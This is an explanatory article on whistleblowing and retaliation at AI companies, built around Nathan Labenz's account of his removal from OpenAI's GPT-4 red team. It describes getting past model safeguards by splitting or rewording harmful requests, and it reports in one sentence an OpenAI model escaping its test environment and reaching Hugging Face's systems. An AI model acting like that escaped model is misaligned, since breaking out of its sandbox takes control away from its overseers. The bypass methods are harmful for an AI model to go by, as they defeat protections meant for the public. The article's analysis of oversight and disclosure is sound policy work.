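# Whistleblowing inside AI companies: how a report to leadership can lead to exclusion from safety work

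## What counts as whistleblowing inside an AI company?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by an insider to someone who may be able to act on it, whether a colleague or a government official. At a company that builds advanced AI systems, the disclosure is usually about what a model can do or whether its safeguards work. Outsiders can seldom check this. In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it.

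*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management researchers Near and Miceli, gives the definition that most scholars start from. It describes whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. A whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to persuade someone who has it. Anonymous reporters count, as do internal auditors and others whose job obliges them to report. Whether a practice is illegitimate is "in the eye of the beholder", and senior managers may consider the same practice proper. The definition excludes members who merely suggest improvements to something they dislike. For AI companies, it has to be broadened to cover dangers that no rule forbids, which makes it harder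 to separate whistleblowing from suggesting improvements.

### Inside, outside and upward

An internal report is a concern that someone takes to a manager, a compliance channel, an executive or the board. An external disclosure goes to a regulator, a lawmaker, an outside expert or the press. Scholars in the 1980s disagreed about whether internal reports were whistleblowing. Some reserved the word for people who went public. Others, as Near and Miceli recount, included any complaint that reached someone besides the reporter's immediate supervisor, because going over a supervisor's head challenges the organisation's chain of authority. Near and Miceli took the broader view and added that even a complaint to the supervisor may feel threatening, since it shows that somebody has noticed the problem.

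Escalation means taking a concern past the people first responsible for it to someone more senior or more independent. Logging a fault in the usual form is a routine part of a tester's job. The tester escalates if they write to the board because nobody fixed the fault.

Staying inside the company does not make a report safe. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people in the industry, cites research by Kohn and colleagues on this. Internal reporters accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, so companies do not punish only those who talk to journalists. The figure does not measure how risky internal reporting is, because most people who report anything do so internally first and would make up most of the cases even if going outside were just as dangerous.

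Conversations with outside experts are hard to classify under this scheme. An engineer who asks a friend at a university whether a finding is serious wants advice, and the friend may have no power to act on the finding. Under the 1985 definition, the conversation is at most a step toward whistleblowing, but the company may see it as a leak.

### When two reports cross

A peer report is a report to management about what a colleague or fellow tester has said or done. Research on peer reporting goes back to *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (Trevino and Victor, 1992), which studied how members of a group judge someone who reports one of their own. *How Managers Judge Whether or Not They Want To Report* (Chui and Stembridge, 2001) treats peer reporting as a kind of whistleblowing with a different direction, in which the reporter tries to control people at his or her own level.

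Suppose a tester called Dana finds that an unreleased model will plan an attack on a water utility if she splits the request into small steps. She files the finding. Her team lead thanks her, but the launch date does not change. Dana then writes to an executive, and in the same week she describes the problem to a friend who studies such attacks, to find out whether she is overreacting. Her colleague Piet hears about that conversation and tells the compliance office, because everyone on the team signed a confidentiality agreement and he fears the method will spread.

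Dana reported a danger, and Piet reported Dana's conversation about it. Both may be acting in good faith, and both could be called whistleblowers, because each saw something that looked illegitimate and took it to someone able to act. Piet fits the 1985 definition less neatly, since it covers an employer's practices and Dana's conversation was hardly one of those. We therefore can't tell who was right from who counts as a whistleblower. If the company removes Dana, she may say that it punished her for raising a risk, and the company may say that it enforced a contract. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2022, has described losing his place after a similar series of events.

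A company can cover both kinds of report in one policy but handle them through separate processes. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers "AI Safety Concerns", such as unsafe model behaviour or inadequate mitigations, and "Misconduct", which includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties". For a credible misconduct report, investigators gather documents, interview those involved and take their findings to a manager, who may impose discipline. For a safety concern, compliance staff and subject experts assess whether the right decision-makers had enough information, and they may refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. A safety report leads to a formal investigation only if it alleges misconduct, such as an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies.

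Under those rules, Piet's report could lead to an investigation of Dana, while Dana's would lead to a review of a decision. The difference is sensible because a breach of confidentiality involves a rule and a person who may have broken it, and a dispute about safeguards often involves neither. But it leaves Dana at greater risk of investigation than anyone who approved the launch.

### Who the insiders are

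People who are not employees of an AI company can also have inside knowledge of its models. Employees train a model and decide on its release. Contractors do much the same work, either through another firm or under their own contract. Outside evaluators from universities or specialist organisations measure what the model can do. Some individual testers have worked unpaid.

Many of them serve on a red team, a group that a company asks to look for harmful or unsafe behaviour in a model, often before release. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the work as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. A red teamer writes prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, then records the prompt, the model's answer and a rating of the risk. *OpenAI's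 Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the company's programme. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being told to. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised testing for risks in the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour.

The version of the model matters here. Some testers receive an early snapshot without safety measures, which shows the developer how much raw risk there is to manage. Ahmad and colleagues note that findings from such a snapshot may be obsolete by the time an updated system exists. So a tester can be right to be alarmed by output that the company rightly expects customers never to see. The tester can't know this unless the company explains its plans.

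What these people stand to lose depends on their position. Employees can lose their salary and, often more important, their equity, meaning a share in the company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Many employees in the United States also depend on the company for a visa, so if they are dismissed, they can lose the right to stay in the country where they would have to bring a claim.

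An outside evaluator's main stake is access to the next model, and developers decide who gets it and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research in which people who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Pressure can also work without threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could put future access at risk.

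Individual testers are the easiest to exclude. In its open call for a Red Teaming Network, OpenAI (2023) offered members pay for each project, told them they might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, and kept the choice of whom to call on for each new model. Near and Miceli predicted that an organisation is more likely to discredit or silence a whistleblower when it depends very little on that person. A company hardly depends on a tester who works five hours a year, and it can exclude that tester without a dismissal by no longer calling on them. The loss can still be serious for a tester whose professional standing depends on early access to the best systems.

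Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern. Ganz and Koch list its usual forms, including dismissal, demotion-like transfers, harassment, shorter hours and withheld promotions. Nearly all of these apply only to people with jobs. For a tester without one, the equivalent is losing login access, and Ganz and Koch warn that volunteers often fall outside existing protections. They also identify a risk for people whose job is to find faults. Lawyers call speech that is part of one's work "duty speech", and an employer may argue that a red teamer who reported a danger was only doing the job and made no protected report. That person would still be a whistleblower under the 1985 definition.

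### The contracts they sign

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the signer from sharing specified confidential information. Members of OpenAI's network worked under one, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses agreements between developers and outside assessors, predicts that the two sides will at times disagree about how confidentiality fits with duties to disclose and with whistleblowing rights.

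A non-disparagement agreement bars the signer from criticising the company, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo, a signatory of the open letter, refused to sign the terms with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. Courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold observe that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even when the lawsuit would fail.

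At-will employment, the usual arrangement in the United States, lets an employer dismiss someone at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI cautions that the at-will clauses standard at American technology companies typically preserve management's full discretion, so a company handbook's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

### Why AI safety concerns fit badly

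Concerns about AI models tend to differ from textbook whistleblowing cases, such as reporting a forged invoice. They are usually about harm that hasn't happened yet and that no law forbids, and the evidence is often information that even an honest company would have reason to keep confidential.

Employees who report a danger are often predicting something that has not happened yet. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. At that point the warning would have been one engineer's judgement about a flaw that nobody had found.

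Some laws protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues may be difficult to prove when experts disagree about the nature and timing of AI risks. Sayidali and colleagues are less concerned about the phrase, because courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. That addresses how large the danger must be, but it does less to address how specific it must be, and specificity is the weakest part of a forecast.

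Uncertainty also makes it harder to tell a report of wrongdoing from disagreement with a decision. When Dana says that the safeguards are too thin, her manager may take this as a suggestion about the product. OpenAI allows its compliance staff to conclude that a safety concern is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Sometimes they will be right, but they work for the company that made the decision.

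The conduct may also be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a routine internal test showing that a new model can, with a little coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company, under pressure from competitors, adds safeguards that its employees expect users to get around easily, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it "highly uncertain" whether any of this is illegal, though a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster. An employee who could report only violations of law would have to guess, before speaking, whether the company had broken one.

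A whistleblower's evidence is often a trade secret. Test scores, transcripts and details of how a model works are what a rival would most like to have, and Bullock and Arnold accept that an over-broad law could let a disgruntled employee take them to a competitor. Disclosure can also create a safety risk. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can speed up misuse, so a tester who shows an outsider the proof may also be handing over the method. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* agrees that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It argues that staff should remain free to go to the public until their company has such a process.

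## How did a GPT-4 tester lose his place after raising a concern?

Nathan Labenz spent about two months in 2022 testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, well before its public release. He came to think that OpenAI's models were gaining abilities faster than the company was learning to control them. The staff who ran the testing would not tell him what they planned to do about this. He asked a few outside experts for advice, and they sent him to a member of OpenAI's board. A fellow tester told OpenAI about his conversations, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the project.

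Nearly all of this comes from Labenz. He told the story in a November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and in an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, recorded on 21 November. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, replayed about an hour of that episode on its own podcast and published the transcript, along with an interview it held with him six days later. No public reply from OpenAI has turned up, and no account from the fellow tester or the director, neither of whom Labenz names.

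Labenz had kept the story to himself for a year. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and Altman was back within days. Labenz thought his own experience with the board might help people understand its distrust. He did not think his complaint had caused the dismissal, and said it had at most "planted a seed". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, cautioned listeners that almost every party to the dispute denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused it. Labenz's story is therefore much better evidence of how OpenAI handled one tester than of why Altman lost his job.

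### Two months with an unreleased model

Labenz is a co-founder of Waymark, whose software makes video advertisements from text. Waymark was a small OpenAI customer known for useful feedback, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave it early access to the model that became GPT-4. In a customer interview soon afterwards, OpenAI staff asked Labenz whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. He said he already preferred it to going to the doctor. He says in the 80,000 Hours transcript that he came away thinking the people who built the model did not quite understand what they had built. He asked to join a safety review, and they invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

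He put his other work aside and, by his own estimate, tested for 80 hours a week. For a while he wrote about half the posts in the channel. The first version of the model would help with almost any request, however harmful. A later "safety" version refused such requests, but simple rewording got around the refusals. When he reported this, staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, and he replied with screenshots.

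Labenz thought poorly of the project. He writes in the essay that half of the team of about 30 were engaged and that most had little skill at prompting, a skill that made a large difference to what a model could do in 2022. He also writes that OpenAI gave the testers little direction or feedback. He had heard that others were getting $100 an hour, but nobody offered him money and he did not ask for any.

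Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article published a month after GPT-4's release, gives a broader and more favourable account of the testing. Murgia counted 50 academics and experts who tested the model over six months. Each worked for 10 to 40 hours, and most were paid about $100 an hour. Many told the newspaper that OpenAI had carried out a rigorous safety assessment.

The two head counts are probably both accurate, because Labenz saw the team for two months near the start and OpenAI kept recruiting after that. Sifted reported that OpenAI approached one tester, Paul Röttger, in the autumn of 2022. Röttger said he reported harmful output, OpenAI dealt with it, and he tried again. Timing may also explain the difference in tone. The security testers Murgia interviewed found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months, and Labenz was gone for most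 of that period. He also worked unusually long hours. Two months at 80 hours a week comes to more than 600 hours, so a colleague who put in a total of 40 hours would have seemed half-hearted to him even after doing everything OpenAI had asked.

Other testers also wanted more testing. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher on the team, told Murgia that such a model needed much more robust evaluations before anyone gave it access to the internet. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that this kind of testing had to go further. Murgia lists Labenz among the interviewees, but the article doesn't mention his removal.

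### Questions that staff would not answer

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4, because he thought the model was too limited to help anyone cause a catastrophe and expected it to do far more good than harm. His concern was a prediction about the next model, not a report that OpenAI had broken a rule. OpenAI was producing a new generation roughly every 18 months, and he had seen nothing in the testing to suggest that its safeguards would keep up.

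In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he recalls putting a series of questions to the staff. They assured him that OpenAI would not release the model in its present form and said there was no established timeline. When he asked whether the company had set conditions that the model must meet before launch, they said they could not share that. When he asked whether there was a plan for more powerful models, they said there was, but he would have to trust them. He says he wanted some reason to believe that a plan existed, and made it clear that he was not asking how OpenAI had trained the model or how big it was. The replies were friendly and professional, but the subject remained outside the scope of the programme.

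A company can have good reasons to keep its launch conditions from outside testers, who might leak them. But because OpenAI didn't share its conditions with Labenz, he couldn't tell whether it had a plan.

He then told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. On the podcast he says he had not yet decided whether that would be someone inside or outside OpenAI. The staff neither forbade it nor gave him permission. As he remembers it, they said roughly that he should do what he had to do. So before any fellow tester went to them, OpenAI's staff knew he was thinking of taking his concern beyond them.

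### The advisers and the director

Labenz next asked a few people he trusted in AI safety research, some of whom he reached through introductions, whether his alarm made sense and what he should do. Rumours about GPT-4 were circulating, but Labenz writes that none of these people had heard a credible summary of what it could do.

OpenAI had told the red team not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. Labenz admits on the podcast that he "kind of skirted" the instruction by putting individual benchmark questions to the model by hand. The results helped him tell his advisers how GPT-4 compared with published systems. A company would find this the hardest part of his conduct to overlook, but as far as he reports, OpenAI never raised the benchmarks with him. He also does not describe the confidentiality terms he had accepted, so it is hard to say how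 far his conversations with the advisers broke them.

The advisers agreed that the gap he described was worrying. They advised him to take the matter to OpenAI's board rather than make it public. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and the advisers believed that several of its members cared seriously about safety and would act on his concerns. He asked for an introduction, and they arranged one.

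Labenz expected to discuss what the new model meant with the director, more or less as an equal. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he recalls learning instead that the director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had never used it. The director was confident of getting access if they wanted it. Labenz, who had access as a customer previewing the product, was astonished. He urged the director to try the model rather than take his word for anything, and to find out whether control was falling behind capability. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

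### The removal

Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team invited Labenz to a video call. They had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and they ended his participation. He later worked out that another member of the red team had told them. He believes this person feared that spreading news of such a model would speed up a race to build more of them. He doesn't explain how he identified this person.

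On the call, he defended himself by saying that he had consulted a few trusted friends, who had directed him to a board member, and that he had not gone to the press or posted anything online. He reminded the staff that he had warned them about his position and had got nothing more from them. In his paraphrase, they told him that this was between him and God, but that he was finished in the programme.

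In both of his accounts, the staff objected to Labenz's conversations with outsiders, not to his approaching the board. He was trying to report internally to someone with authority over the team, which is about as contained as an escalation can be. But he was an unpaid tester who knew nobody on the board, and the project gave him no way to reach it. The outside advisers introduced him, so he reached the board through the same conversations that led to his removal.

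OpenAI could fairly answer that Labenz didn't need to describe an unreleased model to several people to find one director's contact details. He could have asked the staff to put him in touch, or asked a friend for an introduction without saying why. Neither account describes such an attempt. Labenz would presumably reply that he wanted advice as much as an introduction, since he had not yet decided to go to the board when he began asking.

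### The director's source

After Labenz was removed, the director sent him a note. He summarizes it in the essay: the director thanked him for his feedback, had heard that he was "guilty of indiscretions", and would handle the matter in-house from there. That ended the correspondence. On the podcast, he says the note reassured him that the director would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

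The director had gone to "the team" to look into Labenz's complaint and had come back with a judgement on Labenz himself. Labenz does not say which employees the director spoke to. If they ran the red team, the director's opinion of Labenz came from the people Labenz was criticising, who had just removed him and had an interest, conscious or not, in his seeming unreliable.

Any director would have had to speak to the team. They knew what OpenAI planned and Labenz did not, and if he had been indiscreet, the board had a reason to know that too. But a tester who talks too freely can still report accurately that a safeguard fails. The director could have checked Labenz's claim without trusting either side, by using the model for an afternoon or asking someone outside the project to review his reports. Perhaps the director did, but Labenz never found out. By ending the correspondence, the director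 lost the chance to ask Labenz, the one person known to have evidence against the team's answers, to respond to them.

### Where the two accounts differ

The essay and the podcast agree on the main course of events. They differ on several details that affect how one reads the removal.

| Point | Labenz, essay | 80,000 Hours, podcast |
|---|---|---|
| The warning to staff | He told them his position was uncomfortable and felt a duty to inform more senior people | He told them outright that he would have to tell someone beyond them |
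| The fellow tester | Someone he had consulted | Another member of the red team; he does not mention consulting them |
| The peer report | An account of their conversation | A warning that he was considering some form of escalation |
| The reason for removal | Talking to people outside OpenAI | Talking to "some people", which was not appropriate |
| What the team told the director | That he was not to be trusted | Only what the note implied, that he had been indiscreet |

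The fellow tester's report to OpenAI matters most, but nobody has published it. If it said that Labenz had been describing GPT-4 to outsiders, OpenAI was acting on a possible breach of confidence. It may also, or instead, have said that he was about to take his criticism to someone senior.

The order of events is uncertain. On the podcast, Labenz places the removal call after his meeting with the director, yet the fellow tester's warning that he was "considering" an escalation sounds as if it came before that meeting. The director had promised to look into his complaint and may have contacted the team before the call, a possibility Labenz does not discuss. The team could then have learned of his approach to the board from the director as well as from the fellow tester. Labenz said on the call that friends had directed him to a board member, which suggests he thought the staff did not already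 know. Without dates for the peer report, the meeting and the director's inquiry, it is unclear whether OpenAI knew he had already reached the board when it removed him.

Some of the story must have left written records, including the access email, his reports on Slack, the director's note and his later correspondence with OpenAI. He quotes a few phrases from these, and on the podcast he insists that "indiscretions" was the exact word in the note, but he does not reproduce the note in full. His memory is the only evidence for the warning to staff, the talks with advisers, the meeting with the director and the removal call. Speaking about a year after the events, he said the director's remark about being able to get access felt "tattooed" on his brain, but he had recalled it so often that the memory might be corrupted.

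Much of both versions of his account is praise for OpenAI, and Waymark still valued its place on OpenAI's website, so he had reasons to avoid harsh criticism of the company. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though he could still be honestly mistaken about who said what, and when.

### What he did next

Labenz thought about going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress. He decided to wait, partly because he was worn out after two months of neglecting everything else and partly because he could tell the story later. The director had also promised to keep the question open.

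A few weeks later, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a less capable model than GPT-4. Labenz tried his old red-team prompts on it the same day. Its safeguards worked far better than any he had seen in testing, though users found plenty of ways around them. He took the choice of a weaker model as a sign that OpenAI was trying out its controls before releasing GPT-4. He wrote to the team to say so and got a friendly reply.

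According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he told OpenAI in a later message that keeping testers so uninformed was dangerous for the company. He warned that some future testers would become radicalised if it showed them alarming systems and explained nothing. If the company disliked his consulting a few expert friends, he argued, its approach risked provoking something worse. He says OpenAI acknowledged this, said it had learned a lot from the first round, and promised to do some things differently, though he does not specify what. He found the company easier to talk to after his removal, because by then its staff could see that he was not trying to harm them or make himself famous.

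Labenz's opinion of OpenAI rose through 2023, as Altman spoke publicly about extreme risks and the company announced new safety work. He came to believe that things had always been better than they looked from the red team, where he had seen only a small part of the company's work at a very early stage. OpenAI's partner Microsoft, for example, was studying GPT-4's abilities in depth. Labenz writes that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard if he had known. He would probably have been slower to go to the board, too. If so, OpenAI might have avoided the whole affair by telling testers a little more about work it preferred to keep private.

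One of the failures he had formally reported stayed in GPT-4 through successive updates over the following year. He tested for it each time and wrote to OpenAI again, and the company thanked him each time. Only the version it previewed in November 2023 refused the most blatant form of the request. He had said nothing in public about this weakness, partly to avoid advertising it to criminals. But he also told listeners that he had experienced "a little bit of tit for tat" from OpenAI and had no appetite for more. By his own account, then, his removal was one reason he kept quiet about a separate safety problem.

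### What the board knew about GPT-4

No other witness appears to have confirmed that a director had not used GPT-4 by the autumn of 2022, but there is later evidence that the board had an incomplete and sometimes false picture of the model.

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee the company shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, then a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

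On a podcast in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on multiple occasions, Fortune (2024) reported. In 2026, she testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to not being informed about things, according to the Daily Journal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman.

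All this makes Labenz's account of the director more believable. A board that heard about ChatGPT from social media could easily have included someone who had only seen a demonstration of GPT-4. Still, Toner was on one side of a bitter dispute, and her complaints are about what Altman told the board, whereas Labenz's story depends on what unnamed staff told one director about one tester. Poor briefing also cannot explain everything Labenz described, because the director knew that the model existed and expected to get access on request. Labenz blames both Altman, for not making it clear that GPT-4 needed the board's attention, and the director, for not bothering to try it.

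Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, responded to Toner in a statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024). He said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues, and cited an independent review that had concluded the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security, or over the pace of development. His response addresses the board's motives in November 2023, but not whether directors had received accurate information about GPT-4 a year earlier, when one of them was deciding how far to believe Labenz.

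## Why would an insider report a colleague for discussing safety?

Labenz believes the tester who reported him feared that news of GPT-4 would speed up the race to build such systems and let it get further out of control. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he adds that he doesn't really agree with this reasoning. The motive is his inference; he doesn't say the tester explained it to him, and his essay gives no motive.

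OpenAI had the same worry. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a section on "acceleration risk", the risk of a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings advanced AI sooner. OpenAI says this is one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. If Labenz is right about the motive, the fellow tester took the worry to people who probably shared it.

The race concern is that news of a powerful AI system will make rivals work faster and take less care. It justifies reporting a colleague only if four things are true: rivals don't already know what the colleague is saying, the news is likely to reach them, it would make them work faster, and working faster would make them less careful. If any of these is false, the conversation may still break a contract, but it doesn't contribute to a race.

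### Did rivals already know?

In the autumn of 2022, rivals could have heard rumours about GPT-4 but probably not a credible summary, since Labenz's well-connected advisers had not heard one. Labenz could therefore have confirmed the rumours and added detail. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes how that kind of information can do damage, and defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

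Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Bostrom also describes an "idea hazard", where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb works, others know that the effort can succeed. An "attention hazard" can exist even when the idea is already public, because drawing attention to it can help someone looking for a powerful technology learn which of many possibilities is worth pursuing.

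As far as Labenz reports, he had no technical data to give away. OpenAI's staff never told him how they had trained the model or how big it was, and outsiders guessed as high as 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He could say that a language model now matched experts on many routine tasks, which was closer to an idea or attention hazard. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on language models might have found that very useful.

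What Labenz knew would not have stayed useful to a rival for long. OpenAI removed him in about late October 2022, launched ChatGPT a few weeks later and released GPT-4 in March 2023. A rival that had heard everything he knew would have learned it about five months before the general public. OpenAI had also given early access to customers as small as Waymark and encouraged them to explore new products with the model, so a determined rival could have asked other people.

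The risk of the news reaching a rival through Labenz depended on whom he told. He describes his advisers as a small group of leading thinkers in the field, some in positions of influence, but does not name them or their employers. AI safety researchers often work for AI companies or have friends who do, so the news could have reached a rival through them. But these advisers told him to go to the board and keep the matter out of public view, which suggests that they were inclined to be discreet.

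Trying to stop the conversation was also risky. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is valuable. Labenz considered going to a major news outlet after OpenAI removed him, so the peer report could have led to the publicity it was meant to prevent.

### Would the news have made rivals faster?

OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to GPT-4's launch would affect acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. Based on its recent launches, OpenAI cautions that quiet publicity may achieve little when a model has new abilities that people can easily use.

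These predictions were about a worldwide launch, and a handful of private conversations would presumably matter much less. OpenAI launched without waiting the further six months. An insider who took the race concern seriously had a stronger reason to object to the launch date than to Labenz's consultations. The company could answer that a launch has benefits to weigh against the risk, but a warning to the board might have benefits too.

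Private talk can start a race, as a case from the history of nuclear weapons shows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

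Rotblat's colleagues were trusted experts, much like the people Labenz consulted, so their example supports the fellow tester's fear. But Rotblat acted on a guess about Germany, not on news of a German success, and later decided he had overestimated the threat. Secrecy does not stop people from racing against a rival they imagine, and it can make it harder for them to learn that they are wrong.

With language models, rivals could also learn a lot by watching the market. Labenz believes that ChatGPT drew more early users than anyone had guessed in OpenAI's internal pool, even though it ran on a weaker model than GPT-4. He had heard that the company's revenue rose from roughly $2 million a month in 2022 to perhaps $125 million a month by the end of 2023. Those figures probably encouraged rivals more than any tester could have.

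The effect of such news is hard to separate from the progress rivals were making anyway. Labenz lists several lines of research that many groups were pursuing at once, often successfully, and writes that this left him more persuaded by OpenAI's argument that very powerful AI cannot realistically be avoided. If he is right, a leak in 2022 could have helped a rival build its next model somewhat sooner, but would not have determined whether the rival built one.

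### Would rivals have taken less care?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument for the last premise. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner builds a safe AI with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A high µ represents a technology where capability matters a lot and skimping on safety gains a team little.

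The teams also dislike losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

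If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams can be careful while weak ones gamble. If every capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap between the best two teams, Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ, which is worth doing as long as *s* × *e* is bigger than Δ. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, where the challenge is no longer worthwhile.

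For two teams and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

More knowledge means more danger at both levels of enmity, as the fellow tester is supposed to have feared. Armstrong and colleagues think it realistic that AI developers don't know their own capability, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. A rival that heard how well a large language model like GPT-4 can work would learn something about its own prospects as well as OpenAI's. In the table, learning one's own capability causes the larger increase in danger, from 0% to 33%.

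But the size of the lead matters too. When Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe, because no rival is close enough to have a reason to challenge it. Labenz described GPT-4 as leaps ahead of anything the public had seen. In this model, a rival that learned it was too far behind to catch up would have no reason to skimp on safety. The danger is greatest when rivals learn that the race is close, and Labenz could not know how close the other companies' unreleased models were.

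The table also shows that reducing enmity can lower the risk more than secrecy does. With an enmity of 1, hiding rivals' capabilities lowers the risk from 42% to 33%, while halving the enmity and keeping all capabilities public lowers it to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, so a company that hides its progress may be giving up the larger reduction in risk for the smaller one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, openness can be safer even if trust doesn't change. With µ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

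The model treats each team's capabilities as fixed, so it leaves out the most obvious way a rival would respond to news about GPT-4, which is to hire more people or buy more computers. It therefore supports the premise that teams would take less care but gives no reason to think that rivals would invest more.

In the model, safety is also purely a disadvantage to developers. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. Labenz's testing suggests that this is only partly reassuring. The first version of GPT-4 was already powerful and readily did what its user asked, and its power did not depend on the separate step of training it to refuse harmful requests. Commercial pressure should make a rushed company keep its AI reliable, but gives it less reason to keep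 safeguards against misuse.

### One person out of thirty

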